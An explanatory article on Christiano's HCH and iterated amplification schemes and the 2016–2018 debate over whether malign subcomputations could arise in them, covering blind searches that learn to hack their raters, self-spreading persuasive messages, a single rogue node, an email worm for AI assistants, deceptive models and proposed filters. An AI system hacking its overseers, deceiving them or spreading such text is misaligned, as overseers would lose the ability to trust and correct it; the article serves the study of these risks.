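# Malign subcomputations in iterated amplification and HCH, 2016–2018

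## What are HCH and iterated amplification?

HCH and iterated amplification are connected proposals from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their users want. Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI when the first experiments came out, developed them between 2016 and 2018. HCH is an idealisation in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who may consult further copies. Iterated amplification trains an AI model to behave roughly as such a group would.

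Christiano hoped that a group of trustworthy people would itself be trustworthy, and that a model trained to imitate the group would be too. But he and his critics both took seriously the risk that a very large group of consultations, or a model trained on one, could come to contain a malign subcomputation, a process that works intelligently toward a goal nobody intended. Writers at the time often called such a process a "daemon" if it arose by accident inside a trained model.

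### The missing training signal

Training a model on a task requires a way to judge how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that feedback can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or demonstrate good behaviour by steering a robot remotely. But no single person can take in enough information to judge with confidence the design of a city's transit system, an economic policy, or the security management of a large computer network. People could in principle wait to see how the transit system turns out, but each new data point would take ten years.

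The usual way around this is to use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what people want. Proxies become unreliable when a model is trained hard to optimize them. A model trained hard enough on users' reported satisfaction, for example, may learn to fake good results or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano wanted a training signal for tasks beyond human scale that did not depend on such a proxy.

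### HCH, weak and strong

Christiano started from an idealisation called HCH, which he defined in January 2016. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym of the sort that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had suggested. Christiano thought HCH was the best way he then had to say precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be, but he added that it had plenty of problems.

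Nobody can run HCH as defined, since it needs perfect imitation and unlimited copies. Ought, a research organisation that studied how people break hard problems into small ones, describes a finite version in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. In this version, a worker has fifteen minutes for a task and may hand parts of it to other workers, who follow the same rule. The total number of calls has a fixed limit, and removing that limit gives HCH.

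An example with small numbers helps. Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better, that each node (one consultation, with one human or model handling one question) may ask ten sub-questions, and that there are three levels below the top. The top node asks ten questions, those ten nodes ask a hundred between them, and the hundred ask a thousand. The tree then has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. One path through it, built from the decomposition that Christiano and colleagues sketch, runs from "which design is better?" to "what does each cost in total?", from there to "how should immediate costs weigh against distant ones?", and ends at "what interest rate would the city pay on its debt?". The node at the bottom answers from its own knowledge, the node above combines that answer with nine others, and so on up. At fifteen minutes a node, the tree holds about 278 hours of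 thought, or seven working weeks, though nobody in it thinks for more than a quarter of an hour. (Every node is also one more place for a mistake to enter.)

We can only guess how far this could go. A reader asked Christiano what ten levels of ten questions each might achieve, with a day of thought per node. That tree would have more than a billion nodes. He estimated that it could make roughly as much progress as getting from no calculus to general relativity, but acknowledged that most people are less optimistic.

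In the version described so far, called weak HCH, a node receives a question, returns an answer and then ceases to exist. Everything that one node tells another must fit into a message that the recipient can read in the time available, so the top node could not read a list of a million items that it was meant to sort. Strong HCH, which Christiano also described in 2016, allows messages to contain pointers, which are labels that stand for a body of data or for another node. The recipient can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. A node can also ask follow-up questions of a node that it has already consulted. In Ought's account, each exchange creates a new version of the consulted node, and the questioner may return to any version, including one from before the latest message. In principle, pointers and sub-questions together are enough to carry out any computation that a computer can.

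The change also makes the role of the human at the top less clear. If a node can return repeatedly to the same assistant, and the assistant is already smarter than the human, the human may have little left to manage. The term "HCH" also became ambiguous, since many readers took it to mean the weak form while Christiano came to use it for the strong one. Confusion about the agenda was common enough that one reader, after many rounds of questions to Christiano, wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. Christiano has no major disagreement with its answers.

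### The amplification loop

Iterated amplification is an attempt to get something like HCH out of ordinary machine learning. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert and X for the model in training. The amplified system is H together with several copies of X. Training then goes round a loop:

1. H receives a question, thinks of a sub-question that would help, and gets X's answer to it. After a fixed number of these exchanges H gives a final answer. This is amplification: H with several calls to X can do more than X alone.
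2. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, and so learns to produce in one go what took H and all the helpers to work out. This is distillation, and the updated X is the distilled model.
3. Copies of the new X replace the old ones as H's assistants, and the loop begins again.

At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easier ones for X, and X learns to copy those answers too. As this repeats, the amplified system stays a little ahead of X, and X keeps learning to match it.

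The 1,111-node tree illustrates the benefit of iterated amplification. Suppose that distillation loses nothing and that H always asks ten sub-questions. A model that has learned to copy H working alone does the work of one node. H with ten copies of that model does the work of 11 nodes, and the next model learns to do the work of all 11. H with ten copies of the new model does the work of 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 nodes, and the next round gives 1 + 10 × 111 = 1,111. Each round makes the tree about ten times larger, but no answer takes more than one human and ten calls to a model. In practice, distillation does lose something, because X is always somewhat less accurate than the system it imitates.

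The loop resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a slow search through possible moves improves on a fast network's choices and the network then learns from the search. Go's rules determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no outside score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the replies, which involves judgements of value as well as fact.

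The distilled model does not have to work like a tree either. Christiano and colleagues point out that training keeps only the questions and answers and discards the decomposition, so X may learn a different method that treats a problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often inefficient. It also means that having honest nodes in the tree does not determine how the model trained on their answers works internally.

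ALBA, Christiano's 2016 version of the scheme, alternated in the same way but relied on rewards. *ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?*, a critique of the proposal, opens with an outline of the process. A human, labelled B0, first trains a reward for an agent, A1. Amplification then turns A1 into a slower and more capable overseer for the next agent.

### Why imitate a group?

The case for imitation over rewarding outcomes starts from the weakness of proxies. A designer who rewards outcomes must first write down a measure of success, then train a capable system to maximise it. If the measure is slightly wrong, the system's ability works against the designer. Iterated amplification has no such measure at the outset. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn the goal and the competence together, from the same examples, so that there is never a powerful optimiser that still needs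 to be given the right target.

Someone who rewards a superhuman system for its results has to assess work they do not understand. An amplified overseer has several copies of the current model to help with the assessment, so it should be slightly more capable than the model it is training. Even if ten copies working together do only ten per cent better than one, that still provides a usable signal.

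Distillation does not have to use imitation, however. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments because it was simple. For many important applications, they expected to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it, and Christiano has elsewhere called maximising the overseer's approval his preferred form of distillation. The scheme consistently avoids rewarding a model for long-run results in the world that no overseer has understood. How much safety this provides depends on whether the group's judgement is sound, and on whether the model learns that judgement or something else that happens to match it in training.

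### Aligned, corrigible, malign, benign

Christiano defines alignment in terms of an AI's intentions. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that an aligned AI is one "trying to do what you want it to do". An assistant that books the wrong train is aligned in this sense if it was trying to book the right one.

Corrigibility is a disposition to keep people in charge. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) wants such a system to help him find out whether he built the right AI and fix his mistakes, to keep him informed, and to leave him in effective control of his resources. Other writers often used the word more narrowly, for example to mean respecting an off-switch. An agent could be aligned with a person's long-term values without being corrigible, because it might take power away from them for a while if it concluded that this would serve those values best.

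Christiano put much weight on corrigibility because he thought it would be self-correcting. An agent that simply acts on a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's preferences will build successors that share the distortion. A corrigible agent, even one that understands those preferences poorly, can work out that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so it helps to improve its understanding. Christiano describes this as a broad basin of attraction: the designers need to get the system somewhere inside the basin, and it will then correct the remaining errors. He applied the same reasoning to amplification. A compound system's values may drift as it grows, but the system will keep trying to notice and correct the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility.

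Yudkowsky did not accept this. He worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then develop extreme behaviour when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasoned, rather than being a principle for it to reconsider. He also conceded that his argument was "not at all formal", and that learned corrigibility offers no protection when the learning itself fails on an unusual input. Formal work has since taken up a much narrower notion than the helpful disposition Christiano had in mind. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) treats a goal as corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels, and finds no earlier specification of goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It proposes a procedure for turning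 nearly any goal into a corrigible version without a loss of performance.

The distinction between malign and benign failure comes from a February 2018 post on preventing catastrophic behaviour. A failure is malign if the system applies its intelligence to an unintended goal, and benign if the system is merely incompetent. For example, a medical model that misreads a blurred scan has failed benignly, while one that gives a false reading to advance a goal of its own has failed malignly.

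Christiano admitted that the line between incompetence and malignity is not always crisp. His example is a system that predicts what a person prefers, then searches through all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is mere incompetence, but the search then applies all of the system's intelligence to a goal that conflicts with the person's real preferences, which makes the result malign. He hoped that aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour would sharpen the distinction, though he called that hope highly speculative.

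### The experiments of October 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model receives a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and must find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. The others were finding the distance between two points in a network, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, and finding the label attached to a connected group of points.

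A short program played the role of H in place of a human, and it could only split questions into smaller ones. For example, to find where an item lands after 2k applications of the permutation, it had X compute where the item lands after k applications, then where that result lands after k more. A second model learned to predict the program's choices and took over most of its work, so training needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task. For comparison, training the same kind of model directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown relative to direct training, and used about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presented the work as preliminary and left human questioners for later.

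The experiments show that the loop can be stable and that a model can learn a task from decompositions alone, with no outside score. They do not show whether people can break up interesting real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments measured accuracy and did not test for malign behaviour. It is hard to see where a malign process would have come from, since the questioner was a short program and the tasks were small puzzles.

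### Main texts, 2016–2018

Dates in this literature are easy to get wrong because the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, reposted several of Christiano's essays in 2018 and 2019, and many later readers know only those copies. The forum reposted his definition of HCH nearly three years after he wrote it.

- **29 January 2016:** Christiano defines HCH.
- **2016:** Christiano describes strong HCH and ALBA.
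- **10 June 2017:** Christiano publishes *Corrigibility*.
- **1 February 2018:** Christiano surveys techniques for worst-case performance and separates malign from benign failures.
- **By mid-March 2018:** Ajeya Cotra summarises the scheme in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, hence the common abbreviation IDA.
- **16 March 2018:** Yudkowsky writes *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. MIRI (2018) publishes it on 19 May, with Christiano's replies.
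- **October 2018:** Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei report the first experiments, which OpenAI announces on the 22nd.

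## How could a tree of well-meaning consultations contain something malign?

To explain how a malign subcomputation arises, we have to identify where its intelligence comes from and what turned it toward an unintended goal. A tree of well-meaning people has no obvious source of either. When Yudkowsky pressed the point in March 2018, Christiano answered that misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures inside a system. He wanted to start with agents that contain no troublesome optimisation and combine them without adding any.

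Such pressure might still enter the tree. The nodes might together carry out a search whose result none of them understands. A persuasive text might pass from node to node and influence their answers. Or a node might become malign by chance and mislead the nodes above it.

### A search that nobody understands

Yudkowsky's example was a tree that runs a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution by repeatedly scoring a batch of candidate solutions, keeping the best, and making altered copies of those. In his version, the score is the nodes' approval.

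Well-meaning people could easily run a search that turns up something malign. Suppose a node has to design a transit network and doesn't know how. It might reasonably ask for a hundred rough proposals, have a helper mark each one out of 100, keep the ten best, and ask other helpers for ten variations on each. Each helper does something innocent, such as moving a bus route or reading a plan and writing down "71". After a few hundred rounds, the surviving proposal may rest on ideas that no node could explain. It survived because readers gave it high marks, and a good plan can get those, but so can a plan whose costs are hidden where a reader with fifteen minutes won't look.

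A misleading document is bad, but it doesn't do anything on its own. The danger grows if the candidates are procedures, such as programs for the nodes to execute or long sets of instructions for a team. Selection can then favour a procedure that predicts what the raters will like and produces it, because it would score higher than one that only designs bus routes. Yudkowsky expected that anything much smarter than the raters and trained to get high scores from them would hack them, because the raters are "not secure systems".

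The hostile intelligence in this case comes from the search. The raters' good intentions do little to restrain it, because the candidates adapt to the raters, including their intentions. The raters also keep no memory from one candidate to the next, while the winners accumulate the results of earlier rounds. Yudkowsky compared the nodes to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules for a language he doesn't understand.

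Christiano agreed with much of this, including that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimisation. He said that amplification "only works if we can improve capability without doing unaligned optimization". He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can break difficult thinking into pieces that the nodes understand, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. If they can, the transit node can ask about costs and passenger numbers instead of running a blind search. But if some important problems can only be solved by trial and error, the tree has to search or fail at them.

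Christiano wanted iterated amplification to compete with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns from rewards, and giving up search altogether would make that harder. In a 2018 discussion of the scheme's weak points, he said a tree could easily match reinforcement learning if nobody cared about alignment, because the nodes could perform the enormous search themselves. The hard part was getting the benefits of search without malign optimisation. Another participant suggested searching small problems first, learning which options are safe to ignore, and using that knowledge to prune larger searches. That would reduce the computation needed, though the nodes may not know why the learned pruning rules work.

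Language models already serve as parts of evolutionary searches. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, models propose changes to programs and the system builds on the versions that score well. Engineers set up that search deliberately, and automatic tests score the programs. A tree of helpful models that starts a search nobody planned and produces something hostile to its raters is still a thought experiment, as far as anyone has publicly reported.

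### Telling people not to run arbitrary programs

Defenders of HCH respond to the genetic-algorithm case by arguing that HCH is only a group of people, and people can follow instructions. If the instructions forbid running arbitrary programs, the defenders say, there is a strong case that the group as a whole will be aligned.

The rule excludes the blatant version, in which a node receives a long list of machine instructions and has its helpers carry them out line by line. It is harder to apply when no node can tell that a program is running. A critic of meta-execution, the variant in which no node sees the whole input, pointed out in 2018 that a tree needs only two pointers to run a program, one to the contents of a memory tape and one to the current position on it. Each node just reads one symbol, writes another and passes both pointers on, which looks like any other clerical task.

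A tree of consultations could end up running a malign computation without anyone planning it. Systems built for other purposes often turn out to be capable of arbitrary computation, and attackers exploit this. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who cannot add code to a machine builds a new program by chaining together fragments of the code already there. Careful, predictable nodes could be chained together in the same way. A node could guard against this by refusing every task whose purpose it can't see, but the tree would then lose much of its value, which comes from people doing small jobs without the full picture.

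A further objection is that groups can go wrong without running any program, so a rule against running programs would not prevent every failure. Human societies include many sensible people, yet they frequently do things that no intelligent person would have decided on. In a bank run, each depositor acts reasonably by withdrawing money before the others do, and together they ruin a bank that might have survived.

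The comparison makes HCH look a little worse than it should, because depositors have rival interests, as do countries in an arms race, whereas the nodes of a tree are copies of one person, all working on the same question. That removes many of the ways in which societies fail, but not rumours, panics or fashions in bad advice, which spread even among people who wish each other no harm. The use of copies may make these worse, because a story that convinces one copy of Hugh will probably convince the next if it arrives in similar circumstances, while a story that convinces one villager may not convince her neighbour. The instruction seems worth giving, but it offers little protection against anything that works by persuasion.

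### A message that spreads

The 1,111-node tree shows how persuasion could spread. Suppose each node asks its ten sub-questions one at a time, so an early answer can affect the later questions, and trouble starts in the first chain of questions.

1. A node on the bottom level has to say what the builders of large transit systems most regret. It replies with a stirring paragraph, which claims that projects fail because advisers are too timid to insist on one great principle, and that anyone who sees this should quote the paragraph in every question and answer from now on. The node means well and believes what it has written.
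2. The node above finds the paragraph convincing and quotes it in its nine remaining sub-questions. Eleven nodes now have it. The node also quotes it in its own answer.
3. The next node up reads that answer and does the same. Its nine remaining sub-questions go to nodes that each consult ten others, so the paragraph reaches 111 nodes.
4. The top node reads the paragraph in the first answer it receives, and puts it into the questions for the other nine branches. All 1,111 nodes have now seen it, and the final answer recommends whichever transit design best honours the great principle.

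This is the worst case, since the paragraph appears as early as possible and convinces every reader. If it convinced only half of its readers, it would get from the bottom to the top one time in eight, because it has to convince three readers in a row. It spreads downward more easily. A convinced node writes to as many as ten others, so the number of convinced nodes tends to grow from level to level as long as the paragraph convinces more than one reader in ten. But the nodes at the bottom have nobody to pass it to, and the paragraph can affect the final answer only if it comes back up in the replies.

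To persist like this, a message must be short enough for a node to read in fifteen minutes. It must convince the reader and also give the reader a reason to repeat it, since people don't repeat everything that convinces them. It must keep its effect when reworded, because nodes summarise. The answers that carry it must still look like answers, or the node above will discard them and ask again. Strong HCH makes rewording less of an obstacle, because a node can pass on a pointer to the exact original text.

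At the start there is hardly any intelligence in this process, since a paragraph is not an agent. The intelligence comes from the nodes it convinces, which work out how to apply the principle, answer doubts about it, and phrase it so that the next reader takes it seriously. They end up using their ability to keep the message going, a goal that nobody chose. If many versions circulate, the ones that nodes repeat most will crowd out the rest. This is memetic selection, by analogy with the natural selection of genes.

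In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano wrote that he might expect memetic selection in a large enough group of humans, and that it could produce systems with something like beliefs of their own. He also warned that a team may behave badly on exotic inputs even if no member is exposed to them.

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a self-spreading text, a "worm" for email assistants that run on language models. The worm was an email whose wording led an assistant to copy it into its own replies, which carried it to other people's assistants. The researchers designed the text to spread, so their experiment shows that text can spread this way, but not whether such text would arise in a system where nobody wants it.

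### Adversarial examples or attractors?

In a later debate about that question in HCH, some people compared the dangerous texts to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In a well-known case, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. The human equivalent might be a pattern of flashing lights that triggers a seizure, or a string of words with a similarly powerful effect. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate, but they rarely turn up unless a powerful adversary is looking for them.

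The rival comparison is with attractors. In the mathematics of systems that change over time, an attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby states move toward, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. A pattern of messages would be an attractor if nodes that received a slightly garbled version tended to send out a less garbled one.

The flashing lights do badly by this standard because each viewer would have to reproduce the sequence exactly for the next, and nothing would correct the first mistake, which would ruin it. A grievance is much more likely to survive, because if one person retells it badly, the next person's own indignation makes up for what was lost. The most durable patterns in a tree might therefore look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human tendencies.

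The two pictures suggest different precautions. An attractor can arise without an attacker, since human nature pushes answers toward it, but designers may be able to remove it by changing the nodes' instructions, the time limit or the person. They could also look for attractors by running trees of moderate size and watching where the answers drift. Many of the attractors they found would be benign. For instance, if every node added one more caveat, all answers would drift toward "more research is needed", which is useless but doesn't come from a hostile intelligence.

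At least one person who had first thought in terms of adversarial examples came to accept the attractor view, provided that HCH does not produce adversaries of its own. That condition is demanding, because a tree that searches for whatever its nodes approve of contains an adversary in the relevant sense. It tries candidates on the raters and keeps the ones that win approval. Attractors seem the better model for a tree whose nodes understand what they are doing together, but adversarial examples also matter once the tree begins to search blindly.

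There is some evidence for attractors among language models. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, when two copies of the model talked freely, their conversations consistently drifted toward discussing consciousness, then toward mutual gratitude and spiritual themes. Nobody had deliberately introduced this pattern, and it sometimes appeared even when a tester had given the model a specific task. But the pattern was harmless, and it arose in a long, shared conversation, whereas every node in weak HCH starts afresh. Nobody has reported an attractor of this kind that works intelligently toward a goal.

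### One bad node

The hostile intelligence might sometimes belong to the node itself. A person might have a cruel impulse on one run out of many thousands, or a model in the person's place might have learned something unintended that only occasionally affects its behaviour. In the simplest version of this threat, every computation of a given size has the same small chance of turning malign, regardless of the question or what happened before. Even a small chance matters in a big tree. If one node in ten thousand turns malign, about one in ten runs of the 1,111-node tree will contain a malign node.

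How much harm the bad node can do depends on its position in the tree. At the top it writes the final answer, but at the bottom it supplies only one answer out of a thousand, and three readers, each with nine other answers to compare, work between it and the final result. If the city could borrow at 3 per cent and the bad node reports 40, somebody will probably notice. If it reports 4.5, the error may go unnoticed and change which of the two designs looks better.

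A clever bad node might do better to deliberately write something like the stirring paragraph. A chance failure can therefore produce the attacker that an adversarial text needs. Asking again helps when a node went bad by chance, because a fresh copy will probably behave well, but a fresh copy that reads the same persuasive text will probably fall for it again.

Language models often make chance errors that later steps build on, but most of these failures are benign. Safety tests have also found models that deceive or break rules in some runs of a prompt and behave properly in others. The idea that one such run could take control of a large tree of otherwise sound models remains speculative.

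### Can HCH check itself?

Christiano devoted a January 2019 post, *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*, to this worry. "Consequentialism" here means computation that chooses actions for their results. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the post a year later in his Alignment Newsletter. According to his summary, memetic selection among 10^100 humans should be much stronger than the evolutionary selection that produced us, and so could be quite dangerous.

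A tree of that size needs about a hundred levels, with each node asking ten questions. The number of nodes may exaggerate the threat, however, because if every node sends out all its questions at once, a message can pass through at most about two hundred nodes, a hundred on the way down and a hundred on the way back. Natural selection had vastly more generations. If the nodes ask one question at a time, as in the example, that limit disappears, because a message from one branch can enter the next. The strength of the selection therefore depends on whether questions are asked all at once or one at a time, as well as on the size of the tree.

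As a remedy, Christiano proposed having HCH inspect its own work through two procedures that call each other, Filtered-HCH and the Filter. Filtered-HCH answers questions as HCH does, except that its helpers are also filtered. Before it releases an answer, it sends the transcript of its work to the Filter. The Filter uses Filtered-HCH to find the best argument that something is wrong with the transcript, then asks whether, given that argument, the transcript is a problem. It does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the majority finds a problem, Filtered-HCH returns a special symbol instead of an answer.

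Much of the Filter's appeal is that it treats the transcript as material from a stranger, whereas the original nodes treat it as their own trusted reasoning. In the transit example, someone in the middle of the tree sees a persuasive paragraph and has a job to finish. A checker who can read the whole transcript could notice that the same paragraph appears in a thousand messages and that nobody gave evidence for it.

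The proposal relies on universality, roughly the idea that an overseer knows whatever the computation it inspects knows. If a malign process tries to break HCH, then in some sense it "knows" why the attempt could work. A universal Filter would know this too, and could block the answer. If failures are random, repeating the check should make a malign answer much less likely to get through. An input that makes failure very likely every time is harder to handle, because the checkers might fail on it too. Shah believed, without being sure, that Christiano hoped to exploit the fact that any malign process must run on top of aligned humans. Only a small part of the computation could then be malign, and a filtered tree too small to host the malign process could detect it.

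It is unclear how well this would work on a pattern that nobody devised. A grievance can spread because people keep repeating it, without any plan for the Filter to discover. Christiano's definition of universality in *Towards formalizing universality* partly covers such cases. It lets an observer treat a process as if it were optimising for something and ask what beliefs would explain its behaviour. He gives memetic selection as one reason for making the definition so broad. He also accepts that someone who selects among many computations may find one that tricks the overseer, and suggests that the overseer should then have to know everything the whole selection process knows. That requirement would be hard to meet for a genetic algorithm, which can produce designs that its own operators can't explain.

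Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he didn't understand the post very well and thought he would benefit from a more concrete example of malign optimisation on top of HCH, one that would work even if the humans only saw a small set of inputs on which they were secure. The stirring paragraph depends on nodes reading open-ended prose, so it doesn't meet that requirement. The computer made from two pointers comes closer, since each of its nodes needs to read only a single symbol, but someone or something still has to supply it with a hostile program.

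## Does a system made of aligned parts stay aligned?

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that a system made of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned. In March 2018 they argued about what else the scheme required. Yudkowsky could not think of an additional assumption that was both true and strong enough to support it. Christiano thought there was one, but he didn't publish a definition of it until 2019.

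### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In Searle's Chinese Room, a man follows a rulebook so well that people who send in questions believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that because the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system could understand Chinese. If he is right, a system can differ from its parts even in what it understands, and he saw no reason why the parts' good intentions should carry over to the whole more reliably than their ignorance of Chinese does.

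His argument about amplification then runs as follows:

1. An agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands. If somebody asks the room in Chinese what it would like for dinner, the man's own taste in food has no effect on the order.
2. In a large tree of consultations, no node understands the whole job. Yudkowsky had once pressed Christiano to describe an amplified system before training compresses it into a model. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the overall plan. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".
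3. Letting the nodes use their own judgement doesn't solve the problem. They may be free to break the rules, but they can't tell when to do so if they don't know whether the calculation in front of them serves a good purpose or a bad one.
4. So if the tree as a whole comes to understand something that none of its nodes understands, the nodes' good intentions have no hold on how it uses that understanding.

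The argument shows that having good nodes is a poor reason to think such a tree won't be malign, but it does not prove that the tree will be malign.

### The Hessian-free challenge

Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to name something that a system of this kind could never do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using information about how quickly the slope of the error changes, without writing out the full Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that describes those changes.

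The nodes in Yudkowsky's challenge are copies of one bright agent who starts out knowing only arithmetic. Each copy lives for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra. He asked how any number of these copies could invent the method, unless they were merely carrying out a smarter AI's program without understanding it.

He wanted an idea with no everyday equivalent. Acceleration gives most people some grasp of a second derivative, but he knew of no comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone to design with it. Even if one existed, he thought a person who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. The nodes could write textbooks for one another, but an idea that takes more than a day to learn could pass through the whole tree in writing without anyone understanding it.

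The one-day limit matters a great deal. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, but he understood that training needed short tasks, because nobody could collect enough examples if each one took a person a month. He also understood that the first nodes would be less intelligent than an average human, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and a day to live would ever invent the wheel.

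He also worried about how such a group could tell whether it was improving. Without an outside score like the one in Go, it can rely only on its members' opinions, so amplification can work only if those opinions keep getting better with more thought. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than a person who can think for as long as they like, but he didn't see this as a serious limit. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them had only a short time.

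### What the disagreement was about

Christiano said he had never argued that a system of aligned neurons must be aligned. His plan to add ability without adding harmful optimisation pressures relies on induction. If the first agents are safe and every later step preserves that safety, the final system is safe too, however little any single node understands.

Whether the system stays aligned depends mostly on how its agents are combined. Christiano conceded that aligned agents running a genetic algorithm they didn't understand would put the scheme "back to square one", so his induction depends on how the tree gains its extra ability. At each stage, somebody could notice a step in a bad direction if the tree arrives at Hessian-free optimisation through questions whose answers the nodes can follow, but not if it gets there by blind search or by following rules that nobody understands.

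That brings the dispute back to whether hard thinking splits into pieces that each node understands. Yudkowsky doubted that such pieces could add up to important new ideas. Christiano thought that amplified systems could do things that looked to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. Before running any experiment, he wanted to know more exactly what Yudkowsky expected to fail, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018 and any test would have to use something simpler. (They also disagreed about how far anyone could trust an imperfect copy of a person, which is a question about distillation.)

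### Universality

Yudkowsky had asked for an assumption narrower than "aligned parts make an aligned whole". Christiano offered one in *Towards formalizing universality*, where he wrote that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal, meaning better informed than any particular computation simpler than itself.

Suppose a planning model recommends a tram tunnel even though its calculations predict that the tunnel will flood within ten years. If the group overseeing the model is universal, it will answer yes when asked whether the tunnel will flood, whether it learned this from the model's calculations or worked it out separately. Omitting the flood from the recommendation would therefore give the model no advantage, and the person at the top of the tree can reject the plan without understanding the hydrology. Universality would answer Yudkowsky because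 no single node has to understand everything, as long as the tree can express whatever it understands in words that a well-meaning person can act on.

To make the idea more exact, Christiano had to define what the group and the computation each believe and how to compare their beliefs. The group's beliefs are whatever it answers when asked. A computation may not answer questions at all, so he allowed any reasonable way of reading beliefs into it. For example, one can assume a chess program is trying to win and infer what it believes about the rules, or assume it is trying to play like a human and infer what it believes about people. A universal group has to do better than the program under both readings.

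The group also can't be closer to the truth on every question, because even a silly computation will sometimes make a lucky guess. Christiano therefore considered the group better informed if an outside observer would always go by its estimate, whatever the observer learned about the two sets of beliefs. For instance, if the group expects the tunnel to last forty years and the planning model's beliefs imply ten, the observer should expect about forty. No fixed group can know more than every possible computation, so the group has to grow with whatever it oversees. Christiano hoped it would need to be only slightly more powerful than what it oversees.

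The choice of observer is a problem because a group supervised by Alice can't be universal from Christiano's viewpoint unless he believes that Alice knows everything he does. Restricting what each person in the tree may read is meant to protect them from harmful inputs, but it also removes knowledge that they could use only on longer inputs. Christiano called the definition preliminary. He was fairly hopeful about computations that reason in ways people recognise, but much more worried about opaque ones that "just work" because a search found that they predict well.

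Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, found a difficulty in how the definition assigns beliefs to a computation. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, he imagined replacing an AI that deceives its programmers with a lookup table that lists the AI's answer to every input. The table does no thinking, so a person who examines only its inner workings will find no hidden beliefs and may conclude that it is honest, even though it gives the same deceptive answers.

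No real AI is a giant lookup table, but Hubinger thought distillation could produce something similar. A powerful amplified system might train a model to give unsafe answers even though the model does no optimising of its own. Researchers could then make everything inside the model transparent and still miss the problem, because the relevant beliefs belonged to the process that trained it. Christiano replied that it's easy to be better informed than the table, but that the group should be trying to match the process that filled it in, which can be hard. This reply preserves the definition but makes universality much harder to establish for a real system, since the overseer now has to understand the training as well as the model.

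Another reader made the more basic objection that behaviour alone doesn't determine what an agent believes. An agent with false beliefs can act the same way as one that has true beliefs but reasons badly, so anyone inferring beliefs from behaviour has to make assumptions about how the agent goes wrong. Christiano didn't formally define "reasonable" and called it the biggest source of informality in his definition.

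### Ought's experiments

Ought set out to test with ordinary people whether thinking can be split into small pieces, an idea it called factored cognition. In July 2018, it asked whether people who don't know the big picture can answer difficult questions by each doing a small part of the work (Ought 2018). That December, it reported on its first trials, which included seven one-hour online sessions. It called the trials exploratory and did not count them as substantial evidence for or against the idea (Ought 2018).

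The early participants split up a task, handed out the pieces and assembled the results. They soon found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that the organisation switched in March 2019 to splitting up the checking of an answer, which is often easier than producing one.

In the new design, a judge had to decide what the writer of a music review thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters, so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it, and one gave an honest answer while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between two rival answers and could ask further questions in the same way. This continued until a judge could decide without asking any more. The experts could not lie about quotations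 from the review, so the judges could trust them as evidence.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but the players mostly found tricks that suited music reviews. People made ordinary mistakes often enough that Ought planned to give the same work to several people and take a vote. The trees were also still too big. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments and 42 sub-questions over more than two months without reaching an answer. To get trees to finish, Ought had the two experts agree on a single path to explore.

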